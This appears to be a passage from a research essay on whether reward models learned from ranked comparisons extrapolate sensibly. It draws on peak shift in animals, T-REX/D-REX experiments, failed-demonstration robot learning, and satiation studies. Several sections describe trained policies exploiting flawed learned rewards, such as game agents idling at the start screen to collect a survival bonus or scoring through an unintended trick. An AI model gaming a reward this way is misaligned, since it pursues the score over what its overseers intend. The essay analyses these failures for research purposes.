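Reversion to a constant offers limited protection, for two reasons. The first is that when a system is trained on comparisons, only differences between scores count. Every constant score therefore fits the comparisons equally well, and the training loss doesn't determine whether the fallback score is above or below the scores of familiar answers. In the length example, the 150-word answer scores 3, so the 1,000-word answer would have a 27% chance of beating it with a fallback score of 2 and an 88% chance with a fallback score of 5.

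The other reason is that policy optimisation picks answers because they score highly. Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs that nobody had chosen for their effect on the network, such as rotated digits and sketches of objects. They report that adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, can break the pattern. Suppose 99% of strange answers fall back to a harmless score and 1% score very high by mistake. A system that draws 100 such answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of keeping a mistake.

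*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses theoretically how optimisation magnifies such errors. It uses a single-index model, in which the true reward depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then learns how the reward varies along it. The policy then follows the same exponential rule as under the KL penalty, with a temperature in place of the weight τ.

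If the reward model overrates an answer by two points, the error multiplies the answer's odds against a correctly scored one by about 7 at a temperature of 1, and by about 55 at a temperature of 0.5. A lower temperature optimizes the policy more strongly for reward, but it also magnifies errors in the regions the policy moves to. Higuchi and colleagues derive a range of temperatures that balances the two effects. The range shrinks when an imperfect proxy for the reward determines which training examples get the most weight.

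The analysis assumes that the true reward is a polynomial with an upper bound. Any such polynomial that isn't constant must eventually fall in both directions, and so do the network's units. This rules out a true reward that keeps rising, so the theory is about how well a network with suitable units can learn the peak. It doesn't test whether the reward model continues a trend that people would reject.

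These four studies give good reasons to expect small unnormalised networks to continue the last slope, but none of them measured a large reward model trained on people's comparisons of text. I expect large reward models to show some mixture of continued trends, plateaus and errors, and the mixture may well differ between attributes.

### Peak shift in animals

Animals, too, can respond most strongly to something beyond what earned them a reward. If an animal gets food for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, its strongest response often moves to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

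The classic demonstration is H. M. Hanson's experiment with pigeons, published in 1959. Gray (1970), in *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*, a thesis that tried to extend the result, describes the design. Hanson rewarded 24 pigeons, in four groups, for responding to green light of 550 nanometres but not to a second colour, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group. He then tested them on 13 colours. In 21 of the 24 birds, the peak response had moved away from the unrewarded colour, and on average every group responded most at 540 nanometres. The shift was small, and Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, note that responding dropped sharply at 530 nanometres and below.

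The peak shift does not seem to depend on birds having learned from earlier experience how colours are ordered. Rudolph and Honig (1972), in *Effects of Monochromatic Rearing on Spectral Discrimination Learning and the Peak Shift*, hatched and raised chicks either in white light or in the yellow light of a sodium lamp, at 589 nanometres. They then rewarded responses at 590 nanometres and not at 580. Every chick they tested showed a peak shift, and the shifts were equivalent in the two groups, even though the chicks raised in yellow light were responding most to colours they had never seen.

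Terrace (1975), in *Evidence for the innate basis of the hue dimension in the duckling*, ran a similar experiment with ducklings, but varied whether the unrewarded colour had a shorter or longer wavelength than the rewarded one. The rewarded colour was 589 nanometres. Responses peaked at 600 nanometres when the unrewarded colour was 570, and at 580 when it was 610. A general preference for longer wavelengths can't explain this, because the peak moved away from the unrewarded colour in both cases.

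The effect doesn't always appear. Gray rewarded pigeons for responding to a vertical line but not to a line tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees. None of the 15 birds showed a shift, although two other teams had found one with tilted lines. Gray also describes earlier work by Terrace in which the shift faded with training. All four pigeons showed it after 30 sessions, two after 45 and one after 60.

### Spence's account

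In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed a model that predicts peak shift. In the model, reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Lack of reward creates an opposing tendency around the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response is the difference between the two.

Let both tendencies be bell curves of the same width, and measure distance in widths (standard deviations) from the rewarded stimulus. The positive curve has height 1 and its centre at 0. The negative curve has height 0.5 and its centre at −1. The net tendency at position *z* is then

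$$R(z) = e^{-z^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(z+1)^2/2}.$$

At the peak the slope is zero, which gives

$$z = 0.5\,(z+1)\,e^{-(z+1/2)}, \qquad \text{so} \quad z \approx 0.29.$$

The peak moves because the negative curve takes more from the rewarded stimulus itself than from stimuli slightly farther away. Beyond the peak, both curves die out. A straight line through the values at the two trained stimuli behaves very differently:

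| Position in widths | Spence's net response | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.47 |

Both learners prefer a stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one, so a test at 0.29 widths would not distinguish them. At three widths, one learner hardly responds, while the other responds more than three times as strongly as it does to the rewarded stimulus.

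Spence's model matches some of Hanson's results. If the curves are 20 nanometres wide and the unrewarded colour is 560 nanometres, the net response is highest at 540, where it is 0.58, compared with 0.56 at 550 and 0.44 at 530. But if the unrewarded colour is 590, the same curves give a higher response at 550 than at 540. The model predicts smaller shifts as the two training colours move apart. Hanson believed that the data supported this, but Gray points out that the average peak was at 540 in every group.

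The shift also depends on the unrewarded stimulus lying on only one side of the rewarded one. *When time matters*, a 2026 paper on conditioning, explains that if unrewarded stimuli lie equally far away on both sides, their negative curves should cancel and leave the peak where it was. When the best answer in a ranking is also the longest, the rejected examples all lie on one side, as in Hanson's training.

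### People who find a rule

Experiments with people have produced both patterns. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 people to sort two very similar greens into two categories, then tested them without feedback on 15 colours from greenish yellow to greenish blue. In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the training colours and lower at the extremes, as peak shift predicts. By the last third, accuracy no longer fell at the extremes.

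A second experiment suggested why. Of the 74 people whose results the researchers analysed, 42 could describe the difference between the training colours. Only the other 32 began with a peak shift and changed during the test. The 42 were more accurate at the extremes from the start, presumably because they already had a rule such as "the bluer one goes on the left", which is easiest to apply to the bluest square.

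Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, made such a rule less useful. Their participants sorted patterns of nine circles that differed in colour and size, and were told to attend to one of the two. That attribute helped with every test pattern for one group, but with only half for the other. In two experiments, accuracy kept rising towards the extremes in the first group, while the second group showed a peak shift. People seem to learn both the rule and what the examples look like, and to rely on resemblance when the rule doesn't help.

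A learner's bias towards extremes is not evidence that anyone wants them. Hanson's pigeons responded most to a colour that had never brought them food in training, and a person who reliably sorts the bluest square into the "bluer" category hasn't said they like blue. Likewise, a reward model's high score for a 1,000-word answer is evidence of how that model generalises.

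## Robots and games: where extrapolating from rankings has worked and failed

Researchers can test reward extrapolation directly in video games and simulated robot tasks because they already know the true reward. They can hide it while a system learns from ranked attempts, then use it to measure whether the system does better than the best attempt it saw. Brown and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), in 2019. It outperformed the best attempt it learned from in most of their tasks, often by a wide margin, and failed completely in a few.

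### How T-REX works

T-REX begins with several attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. In most of the experiments, the attempts came from a program learning the task from the true score. The researchers saved copies of the program at intervals, recorded an attempt by each, and ranked the attempts by that score. For each Atari game they used 12 attempts, which make 66 pairs.

To get far more training examples, the researchers cut the attempts into clips. For most of the Atari games they drew 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, with each observation a stack of four video frames. Each clip was given the rank of the attempt it came from, so a clumsy moment in a good attempt counted as better than a skilful moment in a bad one. This made individual comparisons less reliable.

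A neural network then gives every observation a reward, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss raises the scores of clips from better attempts relative to clips from worse ones. The researchers blanked out the parts of the screen that show the game score and remaining lives so the network couldn't use them. A new program then learns to play by reinforcement learning, using the network's output as its reward. In the Atari experiments this stage lasted 50 million frames, with no further human judgements and no access to the game score.

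Because the score is a sum, a second minute of the same play adds as much as the first. The network can learn to penalise a situation visible in the frames, but it can learn that a player has done enough of something only if the frames show how much the player has already done.

The way clips were chosen also favours rewards that keep rising. In every game except Enduro, the clip from the better attempt started no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoided comparing the end of a bad attempt with the start of a good one, and Brown and colleagues add that it encourages rewards that increase steadily as the player makes progress. If two attempts are equally long and the start times are otherwise random, the rejected clips start halfway through on average and the preferred clips three quarters of the way through. The learned reward will therefore tend to credit anything that builds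 up during a game, whether or not it made the better attempts better.

### Results with rankings from the true score

The robot experiments used three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. In the weakest set of demonstrations, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, covered at most 12.5 units of distance, and T-REX learned from them to cover 46.9. With a stronger set, it covered 143.4 units, compared with 89.9 in the best demonstration. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX covered 15.8 units, compared with 8.0 in the best demonstration, and went almost as far as a program trained on the true reward. When HalfCheetah's demonstrations showed only crawling, T-REX learned to crawl faster but kept the same gait.

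Results for the four-legged Ant were much worse. The best attempt in the set covered 54.6 units, but T-REX learned to cover only 7.3. The learned reward correlated less closely with the true one than in the other two tasks.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. The table also includes a second experiment, in which people ranked the same demonstrations by watching videos. Each T-REX score is the average of 30 games by the best of three trained programs.

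| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

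In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the learned reward also tracked the true score when play was far better than in any demonstration. The Space Invaders frames with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's protective barriers intact, which no demonstration had achieved. This is good evidence that continuing a trend can identify real improvements that nobody has shown the system.

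The learned reward for Pong was wrong, even though the result looks like a modest success in the table. The reward was high for long, close games. The player probably lost all 12 demonstration games, since the best finished six points behind, and a losing player who returns more balls takes longer to lose. Longer games therefore presumably tended to rank higher among these demonstrations, although length is a poor guide to winning.

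In Hero, the player explores a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. T-REX scored zero, which the researchers suggest was due to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. *SPLASH!* (2025) also reports that T-REX struggles to learn good rewards for long games such as Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

### Why Q\*bert succeeded with a poor reward

The largest gain came in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of coloured cubes and avoids enemies. Yet the learned reward for this game extrapolated badly. The researchers watched the trained program and saw that it had found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

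A later experiment by Brown and colleagues helps explain how a poor reward could lead to such a high score. They trained a program that received one point for every time step, whatever it did. It averaged about 17,074 in Q\*bert, compared with 850 for the best demonstration in that experiment. Because a reward that does little more than encourage survival can produce excellent scores in this game, T-REX's success in Q\*bert is weak evidence that its extrapolated reward was accurate.

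### Human players and human rankings

The T-REX experiments also included recordings of novice human players in five games, again ranked by true score. T-REX outscored the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It lost in Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360) and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues point out that the last two games, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze and balance several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies.

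Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk provided the human rankings by watching pairs of videos and choosing the better performance. The researchers collected six judgements per pair, used the most common answer, and dropped pairs with no clear result. The remaining rankings agreed with the true score between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

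The accuracy of people's rankings only roughly predicted how well T-REX did. In Beam Rider, the rankings were 63% accurate and T-REX did slightly better than with the true ranking. In Enduro, they were 59% accurate and it scored almost nothing. In Pong, they were 80% accurate, but T-REX lost by an average of 13 points, which was worse than its best demonstration. Random errors in a ranking do less harm than errors that follow some misleading attribute. In a separate test with Hopper, researchers introduced errors by randomly swapping neighbouring attempts, and performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong.

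### Rankings made from noise

Ranking attempts takes time, and many collections of demonstrations have no rankings. D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation, generates rankings automatically. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, then runs that policy with increasing proportions of random actions. It ranks the noisier attempts lower, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance, and passes the ranked attempts to T-REX. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues started from one demonstration and generated 100 ranked attempts, five at each of 20 noise levels.

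D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It earned a total reward of 973 in HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and scored 95 in Breakout, compared with 59. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points although its demonstrators had won by an average of 3.7.

The program that received one point per time step beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so rewarding survival alone was enough to do this in three of the seven Atari games. D-REX had clearly learned more than to stay alive, since it did better than this program in every game except Pong. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can keep the game going by doing nothing, the program scored 0 and 1, while D-REX scored 248 and 801.

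Without extra examples, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some programs sat at the start screen collecting it. The researchers therefore added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. This correction was sensible, but it depended on someone noticing the problem and knowing that doing nothing was bad.

The mathematical argument for ranking by noise counts wrong moves. Suppose the copied policy chooses the best action with probability β, and a random action replaces its choice with probability ε. With many possible actions, the expected number of wrong moves in *T* steps is approximately

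$$T\,[1 - \beta(1-\epsilon)].$$

With β = 0.7 and *T* = 1,000, this gives 300 wrong moves without noise, 650 when half the actions are random and 1,000 when all of them are. In the nine tasks, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that this pattern may not hold in more complex settings.

Even when the rankings are correct, adding noise only produces examples that are worse than the demonstration. Suppose a driver demonstrates a steady 50 kilometres per hour, which is the best speed for the road. Noise makes the copied policy brake at random and slow down, so the higher-ranked attempts are faster. A reward that continues this trend would favour 60, even though 50 was already best.

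### What the guarantee assumes

Brown and colleagues proved that a learned policy beats the average demonstration if the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than ε<sub>Φ</sub> + 2‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub>/(1 − γ). Here ε<sub>Φ</sub> is the gap between the learned policy's behaviour and the best policy's, and ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the learned reward's largest error.

The proof starts by writing the true reward in each state *s* as the learned reward plus an error, ε(*s*). The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w* whose absolute values add up to at most one. Let Φ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects, and *J* its total discounted true reward. The learned policy π̂ then falls short of the best policy π\* by

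$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = w\cdot(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\sum_t \gamma^t\epsilon(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\sum_t \gamma^t\epsilon(s_t).$$

The first term is at most ε<sub>Φ</sub>. Each of the two sums of errors is at most ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub>/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so together they add at most twice that. If the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than the sum of these bounds, the learned policy must outperform them.

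‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> also covers states that no demonstration reached, so relying on the guarantee means assuming that the learned reward is accurate there, and the more-is-better assumption depends on the same thing. Suppose a robot can move at any speed from 0 to 1, and its demonstrations average 0.25 and never exceed 0.4. The learned reward equals speed. The true reward also equals speed up to 0.5, but beyond that it is one minus speed, because the robot begins to frighten people. The learned reward therefore has no error within the observed range.

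With γ = 0.99, a constant reward per step adds up to 100 times its value. The best policy moves at speed 0.5 and earns 50, while the demonstrations earn 25. A policy trained on the learned reward moves at full speed and earns nothing. This is consistent with the theorem because the error at full speed is 1, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than 200. Here they fall short by 25.

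### Ranked attempts without new experience

T-REX is still a standard baseline. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), for example, compares it with another method of outperforming demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* criticises both T-REX and D-REX for training a policy on a fixed reward, which may be wrong in states that the demonstrations didn't contain. Its method keeps updating the scoring model with data from the new policy.

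*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy without collecting any new experience. It learns a T-REX reward from some ranked attempts, uses that reward to label every step in a larger fixed collection of recordings, and then trains the policy on the labelled recordings. The researchers had game developers in mind, who may have plenty of recorded play but no good reward function.

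Across 12 sets of robot recordings and one 3D game, TROFI's scores added up to 1,052, compared with 1,026 for the same training with the true reward. TROFI's total uses whichever proportion of ranked attempts worked best for each robot task. With 5% ranked in every case, its total for the 12 robot tasks would be 963, compared with 992 for the true reward. That is still impressive, since 5% of one collection was only ten attempts. But a program, rather than people, ranked the attempts in these experiments, using the true rewards stored with the recordings.

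Sestini and colleagues found that in two cases where a learned reward did better than the true one, it made future reward easier for the policy's training algorithm to predict. When they rescaled the true reward in one task to resemble the learned one, performance also improved. The gain came from easier training, so it isn't evidence that the ranking revealed anything missing from the true reward.

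TROFI is also a weak test of extrapolation. It applies the learned reward only to recorded states, and its training penalises the policy for actions that differ from the recorded ones. In the 3D game, TROFI scored 34.5 and training with a constant reward scored 33.1, so the learned reward added little.

### Why these tasks suit the assumption

The more-is-better assumption needs four premises, and the design of these experiments guarantees most of them. Continuation holds because a higher game score or a greater distance always counts as better. No drawback outside the measure offsets a gain, because one number determines how well the system did. For the T-REX robots, the researchers added a standard penalty for large joint forces by hand, so the learned reward didn't have to account for them. Stability holds because the ranked attempts and the final test use the same task and scoring rule.

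Attribution was the remaining part that could fail, and it did. The Pong reward increased with the length of a game, and the early D-REX rewards increased for staying alive.

The successes are still evidence about attribution, that is, identifying what made the better examples better. From raw video of 12 weak attempts, and without being given the score, a network found features that tracked the score even at levels far above any it had seen. But these experiments can't show how often people want more of an attribute than they have seen, because the researchers chose measures for which more is always better.

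A much higher score also doesn't always require much extrapolation. Someone who plays the same way for ten times as long can earn far more points while seeing mostly familiar frames. HalfCheetah's faster crawl is a clearer case of extrapolation, because the robot had to move in a way that no demonstration showed.

### Correct comparisons, wrong reward

Attribution can fail even if every comparison is correct. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct a dataset for which every solution of the T-REX objective leads to the worst possible result. The task is a single choice between three actions: A, which is worth 1, and B and C, which are worth nothing.

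There are four demonstrators. One always chooses A, and one always chooses C. The other two choose A rarely, say 1% of the time, and otherwise choose B. The dataset contains three comparisons, in which the demonstrator who always chooses C loses to each of the other three. All three comparisons are correct, because even a 1% chance of choosing A is better than none.

Kim and colleagues require the learned rewards for the three actions to be non-negative and add up to one. Any credit for A therefore comes at the expense of B or C. The two natural candidates fit the comparisons as follows:

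| Learned reward | Each B-chooser beats C | A-chooser beats C | Chance of all three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to A (true) | 50.2% | 73.1% | 18% |
| All credit to B (false) | 72.9% | 50% | 27% |

The false reward fits better because two of the three winners chose B nearly every time. Kim and colleagues prove that this reward is the unique best fit. A policy trained on it always chooses B and earns nothing, even though one of the demonstrators earned the maximum.

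This failure is a case of misattribution, not of exceeding the observed range, since all three actions appear in the data. It depends on two features of the construction. First, the dataset never compares the demonstrator who chose A with either of those who mostly chose B. Adding one such comparison is enough to give A the highest reward. T-REX would normally include one, because it draws its pairs from a complete ranking.

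The second is the fixed total. Without it, a reward of 10 for A, 10 for B and −10 for C would fit all three comparisons almost perfectly, and the data would not settle whether A or B was better. The original T-REX imposes no such total, so the example is a warning about incomplete comparisons, not a forecast of how T-REX usually behaves.

Kim and colleagues propose keeping every reward that is compatible with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Their method succeeds in the example because its input includes the fact that the demonstrator who chose A is optimal. The ranking method had no equivalent information. How useful the proposal is in practice will depend on whether people can state such limits reliably.

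### Tasks with a target that can be overshot

Extrapolation fails in tasks where success lies between too little and too much. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, studied how a robot could learn when every human demonstration had failed. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), their longer account, describes two such tasks. In one, a robot arm must flip a foam block from the edge of a table so that it lands on end. The block falls back if the push is too weak and topples over the other way if the push is too strong. In the other, the robot uses a catapult to launch a ball into a basket.

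Suppose the block needs a launch speed of exactly 1.0 in some unit. Attempts at 0.7 and 0.9 both fall back, but the faster one comes closer to success. Ranking them correctly gives a learning system reason to push harder, but no information about where to stop. Weak demonstrations leave the most room for improvement, but if they all err in the same direction, they can't show where the target is.

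An attempt that overshoots adds a great deal of information. Suppose a third attempt, at 1.2, topples over, and the person ranks the three by how close each speed was to the right one. The order, from closest to furthest, is 0.9, 1.2, 0.7. If misses of the same size are equally bad on either side, the ideal speed must be below 1.05, because 0.9 ranked above 1.2, and above 0.95, because 1.2 ranked above 0.7. The ranking of three failed attempts therefore puts the ideal speed within 0.05 of 1.0.

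A system can use this information only if its reward function can rise with speed and then fall. If reward is proportional to speed, the Bradley–Terry weight that best fits the same three comparisons is still positive, at about 2.3. The system would therefore push as hard as it could, even though one of the compared attempts failed because it pushed too hard.

Grollman and Billard's method needs no ranking. It assumes that the person was trying to succeed, so good solutions probably lie near the failed attempts without repeating them. *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), a short companion paper, adds that the person was probably doing the right thing where the attempts agree, and that the robot should explore where they differ.

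The method does this with what Grollman and Billard call a donut distribution. In one dimension, it is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre. When the method is set to explore most, the narrow curve is half as wide and cancels the wide one exactly at the centre, so the robot won't repeat the average failed movement. The most likely speeds are then about one standard deviation of the wide curve on either side of the centre, so the robot can try moving both slower and faster than the person did.

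Starting from two failed demonstrations and no reward, the robot flipped the block after an average of 4.2 trials and landed the ball in the basket after 6.7. When the researchers did add a reward for the block task, they wrote separate formulas for the two kinds of failure, so the reward rose towards the target from both sides. The reward was higher the closer a block came to upright before falling back, or the more slowly a toppling block was turning as it passed upright.

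In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard later used a related method to teach a robot ping-pong from failed attempts. The robot performed more reliably than any individual demonstrator, even though the method didn't rely on the assumption that more of anything was better.

The approach becomes less effective when there are more things to adjust. Grollman and Billard tested several versions on simulated mini-golf and on an abstract task with a single correct combination of settings. The best version overall searched around the person's last attempt. It used the earlier failures to help set how widely it searched, but did nothing to avoid repeating them. On the harder, abstract task, even this version needed 335 trials with one person's data and 64,756 with another's.

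Grollman and Billard attribute the difficulty mainly to a lack of feedback on the robot's own attempts. A cluster of human attempts could mean that the person thought success was near, or that the person had already tried everything in that area. They suggest having someone watch the robot's new attempts and grade each as better, worse or no change.

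## Satiation: when people have had enough

How much soup is enough depends on the person eating it, and can change during a single lunch. The one right launch speed for the foam block in Grollman and Billard's experiment depends instead on the block and the table. The continuation premise requires people's liking to keep rising past the observed range. Psychologists and economists have tested whether it does, mostly with food and money.

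### Four ways for liking to level off

In the table below, one unit of something is worth 10 to a person and two units are worth 15. The numbers are illustrative. The last column gives the value of one extra unit that arrives a day after the person had two.

| Shape | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | One more, a day after having 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | +2.5 |
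| Saturation | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Reversal past an ideal point | 10 | 15 | 12 | 4 | −3 |
| Temporary satiation | 10 | 15 | 12 | 4 | +10 |

Satiation wears off with time. A third bowl of soup at lunch is unwelcome, but by the next day the person is hungry again and a bowl is worth as much as the first one was. Exceeding an ideal amount looks the same at first, but waiting doesn't help. Two pillows may be the ideal number for a bed, and a third will give the sleeper a stiff neck tomorrow night as well as tonight. Under saturation, more adds nothing, as with a third parking space for a household with two cars. Under diminishing returns, more is still welcome but adds less, so the third thousand dollars of savings matters less than the first.

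With diminishing returns, "more" is still the right instruction. At worst, a system works hard for the fourth unit, worth 1.25, when the same effort could have produced something better. With saturation, further units are pointless, but they do harm only if they use up resources. Past an ideal point, the instruction is wrong, because going from two units to four lowers the value to the person from 15 to 4. Temporary satiation makes the instruction wrong only for a while. A language learner who finds 200 words enough for one sitting may be glad of another 200 tomorrow.

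A reward model that scores each bowl of soup separately and adds up the scores would give four bowls a total of 40, while the person values them at 4. To get this right, the model needs information about what the person has eaten recently. Conversely, a system that collected all its comparisons straight after lunch might treat soup as something people dislike and never serve it again.

A ranking that only goes up to two units fits all four shapes. Even a ranking of all four amounts wouldn't show whether people have an ideal point or are temporarily satiated if they made it during a single lunch.

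### Liking falls for the food just eaten

In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981), 32 students tasted eight foods, including chicken, chocolate, raisins and bread, and rated each from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then received more of one randomly chosen food than they could eat, and ate until satisfied. Two minutes later, the students rated all eight foods again. On average, ratings fell by 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and 0.27 for the foods they had only tasted. After 20 minutes, the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. Seven of the eight foods showed this pattern, which psychologists call sensory-specific satiety. The exception was roast beef, which students still found pleasant after eating it.

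A second experiment tested whether the ratings predicted what people would eat. Another 24 students ate as much as they wanted of either sausages or cheese on crackers. Their liking for that food fell by 1.06 points, while their average liking for seven others hardly changed. The researchers then served an unexpected second course. Students who got the other food ate 2,937 kilojoules of it, or about 700 kilocalories, and those who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules. Students tended to eat less of a food the more their liking for it had fallen.

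The students who got the same food again ate more than 300 kilocalories of it, although they had just eaten as much as they wanted. The point at which someone stops is therefore only a rough guide to how much they would accept.

General fullness can't explain the difference between foods, since it would lower liking for all of them. Similarity seems to be part of the explanation. Eating sausages also lowered the students' liking for chicken, another meat, while their liking for sweet foods tended to go up. Volume matters too. *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* found that doubling the volume of a liquid food without changing its energy content made people's liking fall further, while doubling the energy at the same volume had no additional effect. A system that measured portions in calories could easily misjudge when people had had enough.

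The state of the body also changes how much people like things they haven't eaten. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes an early experiment by Michel Cabanac in which fasting people repeatedly smelled orange syrup over an hour and kept rating it pleasant. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings of the syrup fell steeply.

Newer experiments have reproduced the basic effect. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, tested whether an eaten food loses its appeal partly by contrast with foods that people can't have. They told some participants that they could switch to another food afterwards and others that they couldn't, but this made no significant difference. Across the 40 women in the two groups, the pleasantness of the eaten food fell by 24.7 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 3.8 for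 the other foods.

Simon, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Savoring Satiety*, gave 23 people one-millilitre tastes of glucose solution and water in a brain scanner. Liking for glucose fell by about 0.12 points per tasting on a nine-point scale, while liking for water rose by about 0.07. In the second half of the session, participants could choose between the two, and all of them chose water every time. The tastes were far too small to fill anyone up. But the study had no comparison group without repeated glucose, so ordinary thirst may explain some of the water's appeal.

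None of these experiments followed people long enough to show how quickly liking returns. It may return slowly when people keep eating the same foods. *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety* (Rolls and de Waal, 1985) reports a lasting form of the effect among refugees in an Ethiopian camp, for three foods they had been eating there.

Variety delays satiation. Wilkinson and Brunstrom cite a study in which people ate 60% more at a four-course meal than at a single-course meal. People therefore keep wanting more food for longer than they keep wanting more sausages. A system that learns from one plate per person can't determine whether to provide more food or more sausages.

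### Sweetness: some people peak and others don't

Taste intensity is useful for studying ideal points because researchers can vary it precisely. They give people sugar solutions of different strengths and ask how much they like each one. In *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, 46 of the 146 participants liked the solutions more as they got sweeter, 73 liked them more up to a point and then less, and 27 disliked sweetness. Researchers could classify most people from a single rating of how much they liked a one-molar solution (about 342 grams of sugar per litre).

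*Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* found the same three patterns among 148 people in the UK and 126 in the US. Those with an ideal point most liked sugar concentrations of 0.25 or 0.5 molar (about 86 or 171 grams per litre). A typical cola has a little over 100 grams per litre. *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* also found an inverted-U group when people tasted chocolate pudding at several levels of sweetness, so the differences are not limited to sugar water.

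Sweet likers may have an ideal point too, somewhere beyond the strongest solution they tasted.

Averaging over people with different tastes can produce a curve that fits none of them. Suppose a drinks company tests four versions of a drink on equal numbers of two kinds of people, who give these ratings:

| | Unsweetened | Medium | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet likers | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
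| People with an ideal point | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Average | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average follows a perfect saturation curve, but no individual customer does. Half the customers would love the very strong drink and the other half would dislike it. A manager who saw only the bottom row would wrongly think that extra sugar was pointless but harmless.

Pooling people's comparisons leads to the same mistake. The very strong drink scores 20 points above the medium one for the sweet likers and 20 points below it for the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two groups' combined choices split evenly, so a single reward model would give both drinks the same score. The same is true of every other pair of sweetened drinks. Testing more people from the same two groups wouldn't help, but fitting separate scores for each group would.

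Real groups are rarely so balanced. In *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, 100 of the 146 participants belonged to groups whose liking fell at high concentrations or never rose. A majority vote would probably reduce the sugar, though the other 46 wanted more.

### Income: a plateau that researchers revised

Researchers can also mistake diminishing returns for satiation. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry, and rated their life as a whole on a ladder from 0 to 10.

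Average position on the ladder kept rising with income, but daily feelings stopped improving. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 reported positive feelings 0.8 percentage points more often than those with $60,000 to $90,000. Above $120,000, the further gain was only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional well-being satiates at about $75,000 a year. That figure, which soon became famous, was the midpoint of the $60,000–$90,000 band.

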